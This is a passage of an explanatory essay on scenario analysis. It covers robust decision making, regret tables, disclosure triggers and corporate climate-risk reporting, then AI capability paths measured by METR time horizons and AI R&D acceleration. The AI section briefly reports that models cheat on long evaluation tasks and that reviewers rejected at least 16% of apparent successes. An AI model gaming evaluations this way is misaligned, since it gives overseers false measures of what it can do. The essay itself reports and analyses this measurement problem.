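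The analysts then tried four packages of measures, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation on farms. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of flow, and started the next measure on the list when they fell too low. In futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the package with every measure and the one designed for reliability, but these cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well. The package with only the measures that most parties accepted limited both the cost and the protection.

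A follow-up RAND study reintroduced probabilities at the end of the analysis. If a manager thought the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, none of the packages was likely to be enough, and the region would need something more drastic, such as water markets or new technology. Managers could then debate whether the chance was above or below 30%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

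The region went ahead with the measures it was least likely to regret, but they did not keep the reservoirs full. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft environmental impact statement, described "critically low storage" in both lakes and anticipated drier conditions. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) refers to the drought's "unexpected severity and length", even though analysts had told the managers a decade earlier what kind of drought would cause trouble. Finding the weakness may have been easier than deciding how to respond to it. The draft statement's central trade-off is between the harm from cutting deliveries and the need to keep water in the reservoirs, and more model runs cannot settle which of the seven states should take less.

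### A regret table

A company without a river model can still compare a few plans across a few futures. Suppose the cement maker also has a small plant with one old kiln line, and can keep the line, switch early to a cleaner one, or replace it in stages. The table gives each plan's cost in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan in the same future. Shell's planners measured the same thing with their phantom scenarios.

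| Plan | No carbon price | Gradual price | Sudden price | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old line | 10 (0) | 60 (30) | 90 (45) | 45 |
| Switch early | 40 (30) | 35 (5) | 45 (0) | 30 |
| Replace in stages | 25 (15) | 30 (0) | 60 (15) | 15 |

A board that follows the minimax regret rule, which keeps its largest regret as small as possible, will choose the staged plan. A board that looks only at the highest possible cost will switch early, because switching early never costs more than $45 million.

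Suppose the board puts the chance of no carbon price at 80%, and the chances of a gradual and a sudden price at 10% each. The expected cost of keeping the old line is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = $23 million. Switching early costs $40 million on average, and the staged plan costs $29 million. The board should therefore keep the old line, which was the worst plan by both of the other rules.

The rules give different answers because minimax regret counts only the worst case for each plan, however unlikely it is. If the board averaged its regrets with the same probabilities, it would get the same ranking as with costs: 7.5 for keeping the line, 13.5 for the staged plan and 24.5 for switching early. The old line's regret of 45 comes from a future that this board gives one chance in ten. A board with no idea of the chances has some reason to worry about that future, but a board that believes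 its 80% would pay an average of $6 million extra for the staged plan's protection, which it doesn't think it needs.

The company should therefore publish the whole table, not just the winning plan, and state which rule it used and any probabilities it assumed. It can also give the probabilities at which the cheapest plan changes. If the gradual and sudden carbon prices are equally likely, keeping the old line has the lowest expected cost when the chance of no carbon price is above two-thirds. Switching early is cheapest when that chance is below a quarter, and the staged plan is cheapest in between. An investor who puts the chance at 50% can then see that, on that estimate, the board's plan does not have the lowest expected cost.

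Readers also differ in what they stand to lose. A bank that has lent money against this one plant will care mostly about the $90 million, since it gains nothing extra if the carbon price never comes. A shareholder with stakes in fifty unrelated companies can absorb a few bad outcomes and may prefer the lowest average. If a company reports only the measure it prefers, it makes this choice for both readers.

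### Signposts, triggers and contingency actions

The staged plan does well in the table only if the company starts the next stage at the right time. An adaptive plan specifies in advance which indicators the company will watch (signposts), the values at which it must act (trigger points), and what it will then do (contingency actions).

Planners can choose signposts with a method that RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. They go through a written plan and mark the "load-bearing" assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong. They then give a signpost to each one that could plausibly fail during the plan's life. They may also find a shaping action, which makes the assumption less likely to fail, and a hedging action, which helps if it fails anyway. The cement maker's staged plan assumes that banks will keep lending. The company could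 show its banks the replacement schedule every year as a shaping action, and arrange a credit line now as a hedge.

| Signpost | Trigger point | Contingency action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing bills | A bill passes | Order the next kiln | 4 years |
| Interest margin on loans to cement makers | Up one percentage point in a year | Draw on the credit line | 1 month |
| Floods at the quarry | Two in three years | Move digging to higher ground | 1 year |

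According to the TCFD's 2020 guidance, a company needs enough information about a signpost to use it, and that information should be reliable and easy to get at a reasonable cost. The company should also review its signposts regularly. The guidance's examples include carbon prices, the cost of wind and solar power, and the frequency of storms.

The carbon pricing bill in the table meets all those conditions but comes too late to be useful. If the price takes effect two years after the bill passes and a kiln takes four years to build, the company will be two years late. The TCFD's list has no condition about time, and it should require a signpost to change early enough for the company to finish the action. The cement maker would have to watch something earlier, such as the opposition's manifesto. But manifesto promises are often not carried out, and in the regret table a company that switches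 early for a carbon price that never arrives wastes $30 million.

No trigger avoids both building too little and building too much. In the follow-up to the Colorado study, more sensitive triggers reduced the number of futures in which the region missed its goals but widened the range of possible costs. Even under the adaptive plans, the region built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, though these plans were better balanced than either doing nothing more or building everything. The "low regrets" options that the TCFD prefers help in several futures, so choosing them makes a false alarm less costly.

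Publishing the triggers lets outsiders check whether the company does what it said it would, which disclosures rarely allow. If the company states in its 2026 report that it will order a kiln when a bill passes, and its 2028 report mentions the bill's passage but no kiln, investors can ask why. The company may have a good reason. Without a published trigger, managers can always decide that the signs are not yet clear enough.

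### Objections

The most serious objection to these methods is that their results depend on which futures and plans the analyst includes. Suppose somebody adds a fourth plan to the regret table, closing the line and importing cement, which costs $80 million with no carbon price, $70 million with a gradual one and only $20 million with a sudden one. Nobody would choose it by any of the rules above, since its largest regret is $70 million. But it lowers the best cost in the sudden-price future from $45 million to $20 million, so the staged plan's largest regret rises from $15 million to $40 million, while that of switching early stays at $30 million. Adding a plan the board would reject has therefore changed its choice from the staged plan to switching early. Expected cost avoids this problem, because a plan's average cost doesn't depend on which other plans are in the list.

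Adding a future can also change which plan ranks best. For example, if banks stop lending when the staged replacement is half done, keeping the line might cost 60, switching early 45 and the staged plan 110. The staged plan's regret in that future is 65, which moves it from best to worst. A company that wanted to recommend the staged plan could do so by leaving out the lending freeze.

Defenders of robust decision making partly answer this problem by searching for futures that would change the conclusion. In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures, and found that the combination did better in most conditions. They had examined only six of the model's 30 uncertain factors closely, so they used an algorithm to search the rest for counter-examples. It ran for most of the time they spent writing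 the paper without finding a plausible one. This kind of search guards against carelessness and against picking convenient cases, but it can't find futures that depend on something missing from the model, such as a lending freeze when the model has no banks.

Another reply is that an analysis with probabilities also depends on which futures the analyst includes. An analyst who assigns probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% to three futures, none of which includes a lending freeze, has given a freeze a probability of zero. This reply is fair, but it shows only that both approaches have this weakness.

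Sceptics also suspect that the method relies on unstated probabilities, since whoever decides that carbon prices up to $150 are plausible, and $1,000 is not, has judged how likely they are. This is true, but it doesn't undermine the modest version of the method. People who would never agree whether a price of $90 has a 10% or a 40% chance can often agree that it is possible. When they can't agree even on that, the company can use the wider range and show readers where in it the plan fails.

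There is also more than one test of robustness. Instead of using minimax regret, analysts often look for the plan that keeps its regret under some limit in the most futures. With a limit of 15, the staged plan passes in all three original futures. With a limit of 10, the staged plan passes in one and switching early passes in two. A company could try several limits and publish the one that suits it, so it ought to justify its limit by something outside the analysis, such as the loss that would breach its loan terms.

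The choice of whose goals to measure matters at least as much. The Colorado study judged the river by a few large measures. *Defining robustness vulnerabilities and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* (2020) examined hundreds of separate water users within the state of Colorado, where a hierarchy of water rights spreads the risks unevenly. A reservoir can stay above its target while a farmer with junior rights gets no water. Similarly, the cement maker's staged plan might be robust for shareholders but ruin the town that depends on the old line, and a table of the company's costs would not show that harm.

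Organisations often can't afford to build the model that the full method needs. There is also little evidence on how much the method improves decisions, because researchers have evaluated it in only a handful of laboratory and field studies. A company that can't afford thousands of model runs can still write down three plans and four futures, and ask an outside critic to add a fifth future.

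## How companies' published scenario analyses have turned out

Few companies publish anything like a regret table or a list of triggers. Most publish nothing about how their strategy would fare in different futures, though some have worked it out internally. In a 2019 survey by the TCFD, 110 of 198 companies (56%) said they used scenarios to form their strategy, and another 37 were starting to. But when the TCFD reviewed 1,126 companies' reports for 2018, only 9% described how resilient the company's strategy was.

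These figures come from different groups, so they don't show that 47% of companies were hiding their results. Companies that answer a survey about climate reporting have probably thought about the subject more than most, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if only a quarter of the 1,126 companies had used scenarios, a 9% disclosure rate would mean that nearly two-thirds of those users hadn't disclosed their results.

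### Disclosure rates since 2018

The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023), its last before disbanding, covers 1,365 large companies over three financial years. The IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent body, then took over the monitoring, and its *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) covers 3,814 companies. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Climate-related Disclosures by U.S.-based and Other Companies* gives that report's figure for resilience.

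| Reviewer | Companies | Reporting year | Share that disclosed resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD | 1,126 | 2018 | 9% |
| TCFD | 1,365 | 2020 | 4% |
| TCFD | 1,365 | 2021 | 9% |
| TCFD | 1,365 | 2022 | 11% |
| IFRS Foundation | 3,814 | 2023 | 11% |

The fall between 2018 and 2020 in the table may only reflect a change of software. The TCFD used AI software to search the reports for relevant passages, and it switched to different software for its last review. It warns readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier reports. The rise from 4% to 11% is more reliable, because the TCFD ran the same software on the same companies for all three years.

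The 2023 figure is also hard to compare with the 2022 figure, because larger companies disclose more and the two samples may differ in company size. In 2022, 16% of companies worth over $12.3 billion described their resilience, compared with 5% of those worth less than $3.2 billion. When the TCFD added smaller companies, bringing the group to about 3,100, the regional rates ranged from 2% in the Middle East and Africa to 16% in Europe, which works out to about 6% overall. If the IFRS Foundation's sample is more like this wider group, the rate rose more between the two years than the table suggests.

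Resilience was the least reported of the TCFD's eleven recommended items in every year covered by its last review. In 2022, 71% of the 1,365 companies reviewed reported the metrics they used to assess climate risks, and 66% reported their emissions. Reporting on resilience differs from measuring emissions because it requires a company to imagine several futures and admit which ones it would do badly in. Nearly 90% of the more than 200 companies that the TCFD surveyed called the resilience item somewhat or very difficult. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Two years on where is the TNFD now* describes lower initial uptake of scenarios for testing resilience than of other parts of nature reporting, so the difficulty probably isn't specific to climate reporting.

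The TCFD's software checked whether a passage seemed to match the recommendation, not whether the analysis was good, so a company could count towards the 11% with a vague paragraph about 2°C. The software could also miss a good disclosure, and it could only read reports in English.

Figures from CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data by questionnaire, look much better. In CDP's *Scaling the standard*, half of the companies assessed had answered at least half of the questions on scenario analysis that match IFRS S2. A later edition, CDP (2026), analysed 10,413 corporate disclosures from 2025 and found that 87% of companies had answered at least 80% of all the IFRS S2 questions, up from 83% a year earlier. Only 31% had answered every question on metrics. CDP's questionnaire prompts companies for each item, whereas the TCFD looked for what companies had chosen to write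 in their own reports, so a company can answer most of CDP's questions and still disclose nothing about resilience in its annual report.

Mandatory reporting should raise the rates, but countries are adopting it unevenly. By September 2024, 30 jurisdictions with about 57% of the world's GDP had decided to use the ISSB's standards or were taking steps to introduce them, according to the IFRS Foundation. Since then some have relaxed their plans. S&P Global (2026) reports that Brazil's securities regulator, the CVM, dropped mandatory reporting in June 2026, before the first compulsory reports were due. Brazilian companies can now choose not to report if they explain why. New Zealand's proposed version of IFRS S2 would not become mandatory until 2033.

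The UK Sustainability Disclosure Technical Advisory Committee's *Resilience and scenario analysis* (2024), a staff paper on whether Britain should adopt the standard, points out that companies applying it must disclose when they simplify their figures for expected financial effects, but not when they use the allowance to do a simpler scenario analysis. The staff thought investors would find disclosure of the simpler analysis useful, along with any plans to improve, because they could then question a company that had opted out of work it should be doing. But the staff recommended leaving the requirement unchanged and monitoring how companies used the allowance.

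### What the reports leave out

In its 2020 guidance, the TCFD listed recurring faults in companies' published scenario analyses. Companies left out the main drivers and assumptions of their scenarios. They gave few figures, especially for the financial effects, and those they did give often lacked the context needed to interpret them. Many told "half a story", leaving out either the strategy or the scenarios.

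Most of this list came from the review of oil and gas companies by Landry and colleagues at MIT. Their industry should be one of the best at scenario analysis, since it has used scenarios for planning for decades. They held a workshop in November 2018 with investors, scenario modellers and several of the companies under review, and then extended a table that Carbon Tracker had made of eight companies' disclosures. Four of the eight had published a financial result:

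| Company | What it tested | Financial result it published |
|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Oil and carbon prices from three International Energy Agency (IEA) scenarios | Change in the present value of its assets and projects |
| Eni | Prices from one IEA scenario | Change in the fair value of its properties |
| Total | A carbon price of $40 a tonne | Change in present value |
| Shell | A $10 rise in the carbon price; a $10 change in the oil price | Changes in cash flow and, for carbon, in present value |
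| BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil | Various comparisons with other organisations' scenarios | None |

An investor can't rank even the four companies that gave results, because their methods and measures differed. Equinor and Eni used whole scenarios, while Shell and Total changed one price at a time. They variously reported present value, fair value and cash flow. Landry and colleagues found that reports often didn't make clear which years a figure covered, and some didn't give the discount rate.

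The period over which a company produces its reserves matters because carbon prices may rise. Landry and colleagues compare two companies that each have 100 million barrels to produce, one over ten years and the other over three. If the carbon price starts at $10 a tonne and rises by $10 a year, and each company's annual output stays constant, the faster producer pays an average of $20 a tonne and the slower one $55. A reader who knew only the size of the reserves would think the two companies were equally exposed.

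ExxonMobil's report was detailed but incomplete. The company compared its own outlook for emissions, carbon intensity, oil demand and commodity prices with a set of published scenarios, but it didn't calculate what the differences would mean for its finances. Investors could see how far ExxonMobil's expectations were from a low-carbon path, but not what the company would lose if the world took that path.

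### A disclosure in words and a disclosure in figures

ConocoPhillips relied mainly on words in its 2019 report on climate risk. It wrote that its approach reduces the impact of future regulation or carbon prices and "helps maintain our low cost of supply into the future". It said it had improved its method of finding the cheapest emissions cuts across the company. It also tracked its emissions per unit of output as a competitive risk, because investors would compare it with other companies.

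Readers can check some of this. They can track the company's emissions intensity over time and compare it with a competitor's. ConocoPhillips also published a chart comparing global emissions in different organisations' scenarios, so readers can see how strict its own are. But the claim about future regulation has no number in it, so readers can't tell whether low costs would protect the company at a carbon price of $50 a tonne or $150, or at what price they would no longer be enough.

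The IEA's scenarios are public, so investors can look up the prices behind each of Equinor's results and judge whether they are plausible. They can also see whether the portfolio loses more value under stricter climate policy. To repeat the calculation, though, they would need Equinor's own forecasts of costs and output for every project.

Landry and colleagues class Equinor's result as a measure of exposure, the value at risk if the company doesn't change its strategy. Oil companies object that such figures mislead, because their portfolios can change a great deal in a few years and turn over completely in a few decades. The objection is fair, but it is a reason for companies to report how they would respond as well as their exposure, which is what Landry and colleagues want. Some investors at the workshop cared more about a company's plans than about its exposure, but others wanted the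 exposure first so that they could judge for themselves whether management would adapt.

A small table can give readers far more to check than either company did. Landry and colleagues reprint a model disclosure in which a change of $10 a tonne in carbon taxes would cost or save the company $320 million in the next year, $1,480 million over five years and $2,738 million over ten. Dividing by $10 shows that the company expects to emit 32 million tonnes next year. Over the first five years the average is about 30 million tonnes a year, and over the next five it is about 25 million. If the company has promised to halve its emissions within a decade, a reader can see that its own sensitivity table doesn't assume it will succeed. (This works only if the company hasn't discounted the later years, so it would have to say so.)

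### Whether investors use them

Investors tell researchers that they want this information. Ilhan, Krueger and colleagues surveyed 439 institutional investors, of whom 51% thought climate reporting as important as financial reporting and 22% thought it less important. The TCFD describes the respondents as likely to have a high awareness of climate risk, and those who already believed that climate risks matter rated the reporting more highly. Respondents could also call the reporting important without committing to anything.

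In a survey by the campaign group Market Forces (2024), most investors said they used their own models and companies' disclosures, and disregarded the scenarios of the IEA and the IPCC. Investors with the least personal concern about climate change were also the least likely to consider climate risks other than government regulation. If these answers are typical, investors do read companies' disclosures, but a company can't assume that they will recognise the name of a public scenario or know what it contains.

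Share prices are a better test than surveys, since investors can lose money by being wrong. Ding, Jona and colleagues (2025), in *Are climate scenario analysis disclosures valued by investors?*, compared the valuations of listed American companies with the answers they gave to CDP about scenario analysis between 2018 and 2022. According to the summary in the University of Melbourne's *Beyond Disclosure*, investors valued companies more highly if they did scenario analysis, especially if it informed their strategy. Investors also tended to prefer quantitative to qualitative approaches, but only when the company had the capability to use quantitative methods properly.

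The result fits the tenfold disagreement among firms in the Bank of England's exercise. Investors may learn almost nothing from a figure published by a company with little experience. But the companies in the study chose whether to answer CDP and whether to use scenarios, and a well-run company may be worth more for reasons unrelated to climate. The study also compares different companies, not two versions of the same report, so it can't show how much more readers learn from a number than from a paragraph.

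The University of Melbourne's summary suggests that investors respond to whether a company seems to take climate risk seriously, which would explain why strategy matters so much in the results. This is a little worrying, because a company can seem serious without doing much, especially if nobody checks.

Auditors may act as a check on what companies disclose. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* compared the text of companies' accounts with their underlying exposure to climate risk. Disclosures in audited financial statements tracked that exposure more closely than the largely voluntary disclosures companies made elsewhere, and seemed to crowd out "cheap talk". Large American firms, which disclosed less, showed a similar pattern. But in 2022, according to the TCFD, companies were four times as likely to publish climate information in sustainability and annual reports as in financial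 filings.

If the cement maker moved its scenario into the accounts, an auditor could confirm that it emits 2 million tonnes a year, that its kilns have a book value of $700 million, and that the impairment follows from the stated assumptions. Few readers can check any of these points themselves. The auditor couldn't confirm that the carbon price will reach $90 in year 8, so the scenario could still turn out to be wrong.

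### Confidentiality

Companies often say they would disclose more if it were safe. In the TCFD's 2019 survey, 46% of 180 preparers said scenario assumptions were difficult to disclose because they include confidential business information. Landry and colleagues note that companies gave this reason more often than any other for not reporting on resilience.

Some of the concern is justified. If an oil company publishes an analysis showing that one of its fields would be worthless under strict climate policy, the company may struggle to sell it. A detailed plan for responding to a scenario can be even more sensitive than a projected loss, since it may reveal to competitors where the company plans to invest.

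The TCFD suggested that companies deciding what to withhold ask whether the information gives them a competitive advantage because it is secret, whether they would lose money if it came out, and whether competitors could use it without bearing the cost of producing it. Its example is the drug industry, where companies publish which products they are developing, how far along the products are and how large the market might be, but withhold the details of the formulations. The TCFD also argued that climate risks affect whole economies, so a company's way of managing them may not be much of a competitive advantage, though it accepted that climate opportunities might be different.

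Most of the cement maker's assumptions are easy to sort using these questions. The carbon price, growth rate and discount rate reveal nothing about its business that a competitor could exploit. The share of the carbon cost it expects to pass on is more sensitive, because customers could use it in negotiations. Publishing a range instead of the exact share would reveal less.

The record gives the confidentiality argument only limited support. Equinor, Eni, Total and Shell published financial results while competitors published none. Landry and colleagues concluded that the field would take "a giant leap forward" if every company matched its peers where they were strong. In 2022, 24% of the European companies in the TCFD's main sample described their resilience, compared with 6% in North America. Trade secrets don't easily explain that gap, since North American companies presumably don't have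 far more of them to protect. Differences in regulation and in the fear of lawsuits seem likelier causes, and Landry and colleagues suggest both for the oil companies.

### Liability

A company that publishes a scenario makes statements about the future, and some of them will turn out wrong. Companies told the TCFD they feared that investors would misread or rely on these statements and then sue. The TCFD replied that most laws protect forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome different. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 provides this protection, known as a safe harbour. Companies can further reduce the risk of lawsuits by checking their reports as rigorously as their accounts, valuing assets consistently and keeping the board informed.

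A warning has to be specific to inform the reader as well as protect the company legally. "Actual results may differ" is true of every forecast. The cement maker could write that its estimate assumes it can pass on half of the carbon cost to customers, and say how much larger the impairment would be if it could pass on less.

The TCFD argued that the legal risk is small by quoting commentators who saw "little to no evidence" of it when disclosures were accurate and not misleading. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few companies had described their resilience when the TCFD published its guidance in 2020. There had been few disclosures to sue over.

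*Climate Litigation as a Financial Risk* (Gostlow, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 811 equity investors and analysts around the world. Most regarded climate litigation as financially material, and many thought it became relevant before any judgment, with early events such as media coverage or the filing of a case. A safe harbour helps a company win in court, but it may do much less for a company whose share price falls on the day the case is filed. A finance director can therefore reasonably worry about lawsuits even if the company would win them.

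That survey covers climate litigation in general, though, including cases unrelated to scenarios. A company can face such a case whether or not it publishes an analysis. Not disclosing also carries legal risks, because some securities rules treat the omission of certain information as misleading, as Landry and colleagues point out. By the time of the TCFD's last report, the American securities regulator had also set up a task force to look for material gaps and misstatements in companies' climate disclosures.

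The TCFD was probably right that a company runs little risk of losing a case over an honest, well-hedged analysis, but it said too little about the harm of being accused. Companies also find it hard to choose what to publish. Some run hundreds of scenarios internally, and a reader may later ask why the worst never appeared. A company can protect itself by stating how many it ran and how it picked the ones in the report.

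Some companies also object that reporting on a 2°C scenario might lead investors to think it likely. Landry and colleagues answer that leaving it out might equally lead investors to think it impossible.

### Signs that an analysis was for show

A company's first scenario analysis will often have some of the faults below, and the company may have a good excuse for any one of them. Finding several together in its fourth or fifth report suggests that nobody there is using the analysis.

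- The strategy does well in every scenario, and the company gives no conditions under which it would fail.
- The company describes a public scenario at length but compares none of its own figures with it.
- It reports a large loss and no response, or a response to a loss that it never estimates.
- Its figures come without the discount rate, the period or the share of the business they cover.
- It calls an assumption confidential when the number comes from a public source.
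- It can't name a decision, budget or target that the analysis changed or confirmed.
- It repeats last year's conclusions word for word after a new carbon tax, a flood or a change in its own business.

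## Describing slow, fast and discontinuous AI progress

A company that tests "a 2°C scenario" has specified a temperature, but the phrase "fast AI progress" doesn't specify a quantity. One developer might use it to mean that the present trend continues, and another to mean that AI takes over its own development within a year. A developer that wants to test its safety plan against slow, fast and discontinuous progress has to choose a measure of capability, describe how it would rise on each path, and explain why.

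### The time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR sets each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. METR then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model could do about half of the test tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it might need far less time itself.

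METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon, and a safety plan should state which one it uses. A business that wants a dependable assistant will care about the 80% figure, but a criminal who uses a model to break into computers can try again after a failure, so the 50% figure is a better measure of that danger.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of the data as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104–158 days. At that rate, four doublings would take about 17 months, or 14 to 21 months across the interval. The hypothetical developer in earlier sections assumed 6 months per doubling. At 4 months, its three remaining doublings would take 12 months, the same time it needs to build its safeguards.

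METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of individual models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum writer who posts as ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings or nearly five months of progress. A developer may therefore know the rate of progress much more precisely than its own models' current horizons.

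Successive doublings of an AI time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cheating inflates scores on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

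In November 2026 METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The time horizon mostly covers work that a computer can mark, so a developer that worries about a model's judgement, or its skill at deception, needs another measure too.

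### Three paths to the same threshold

Suppose a capability threshold is four doublings away and the current doubling time is four months. Slow, fast and discontinuous progress have differently shaped paths on a chart where each doubling is an equal step upwards.

| Path | Shape on the chart | Months per doubling | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, at a steady rate | Straight line | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Month 16 |
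| Slow, and fading | Line that flattens | 4, 5, 6.3, 7.8 | Month 23 |
| Fast | Line that steepens | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2 | Month 11.8 |
| Discontinuous | Straight line with a vertical step | 3 doublings at once, then 4 | Month 4 |

At a constant rate, n doublings of d months each take n × d months, so four doublings of four months each take 16 months. "Slow" is relative, since a model on this path can handle tasks eight times as long after a year. On the fading path, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before.

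On the fast path, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The total time is d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r), where d is the first doubling time, n is the number of doublings, and r is the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one. With d = 4 months and r = 0.8, four doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.41) ÷ 0.2, or about 11.8 months. The total never exceeds 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 months, however many doublings the developer asks for, so the curve becomes vertical at month 20. Nothing real can do that, so anyone who uses this path has to say what stops the acceleration, such as a shortage of chips.

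The fast path is hard to recognise at first. After 7.2 months, the time horizon has gone through two doublings on the fast path and 1.8 on the steady path, a difference of about 15%. Correcting a mistake in the measurement method can change an estimate by more than that. Metavert reports that METR cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 after finding such a mistake. A developer that waits for the data to show which path it is on may lose more than half of the 11.8 months.

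On the discontinuous path, the date of the jump matters as well as its size. A jump of three doublings equals a year of ordinary progress. If it comes during the first four months, the model reaches the threshold in month 4. If it comes in month 6, the model has already gained 1.5 doublings, and the jump takes it past the threshold with no test result in between to give warning. Steady progress can also look like a jump if the developer tests infrequently. If capability doubled every month and the developer tested twice a year, capability would grow 64-fold between tests.

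The number of doublings left is as uncertain as their speed. Few of the abilities that safety frameworks use as thresholds correspond to a number of hours. For example, one milestone that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses is an "automated coder", an AI so valuable to a leading developer that the developer would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the current speed, although no measurement of the trend had changed.

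### A faster pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the fast path comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR relied partly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

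*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR suggests that the lower figure arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

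METR measured well-specified tasks, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even the public part of the data fits more than one path. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos model, with no change in speed otherwise. The unreleased models that METR added make that explanation hard to defend. But in a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

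A developer would plan differently for each reading. If the rate doubled once and will stay there, the path is steady again but steeper. If the rate is still rising, the path is the fast one in the table. If part of the gain was a jump, the next big model might bring another. A single year of scores isn't enough to tell which reading is right, so a resilience disclosure should test all of them.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the rate might keep rising. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more training compute and through algorithms that get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from algorithms has to triple for total growth to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

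Researchers find better algorithms both by thinking and by running experiments, which need compute. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and compute matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. To allow for other assumptions, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. The increase may be ten times by now, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

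If AI already multiplies researchers' work by ten, a better model could multiply it by more and shorten the wait for the next one. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main reason for doubt is that each discovery makes the next one harder, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Progress speeds up further only if that help grows faster than the difficulty.

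### Other companies and other measures

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in recent gains.

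The two statements could both be true. If discoveries are getting harder, AI could be doing a great deal of the work while the index rises no faster than before. An index of results can't show how much slower progress would have been without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or may have been less careful in an interview than the company was in its report.

Companies' records of everyday work show much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For the best models as of 1 September, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios were still 33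 and 41.

A large difference in time horizons doesn't settle the argument about speed, since a 12-minute horizon can double as quickly as a 26-hour one. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence that usefulness less than doubles when the benchmark horizon doubles. The evidence is limited, however, because Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has published little comparable data.

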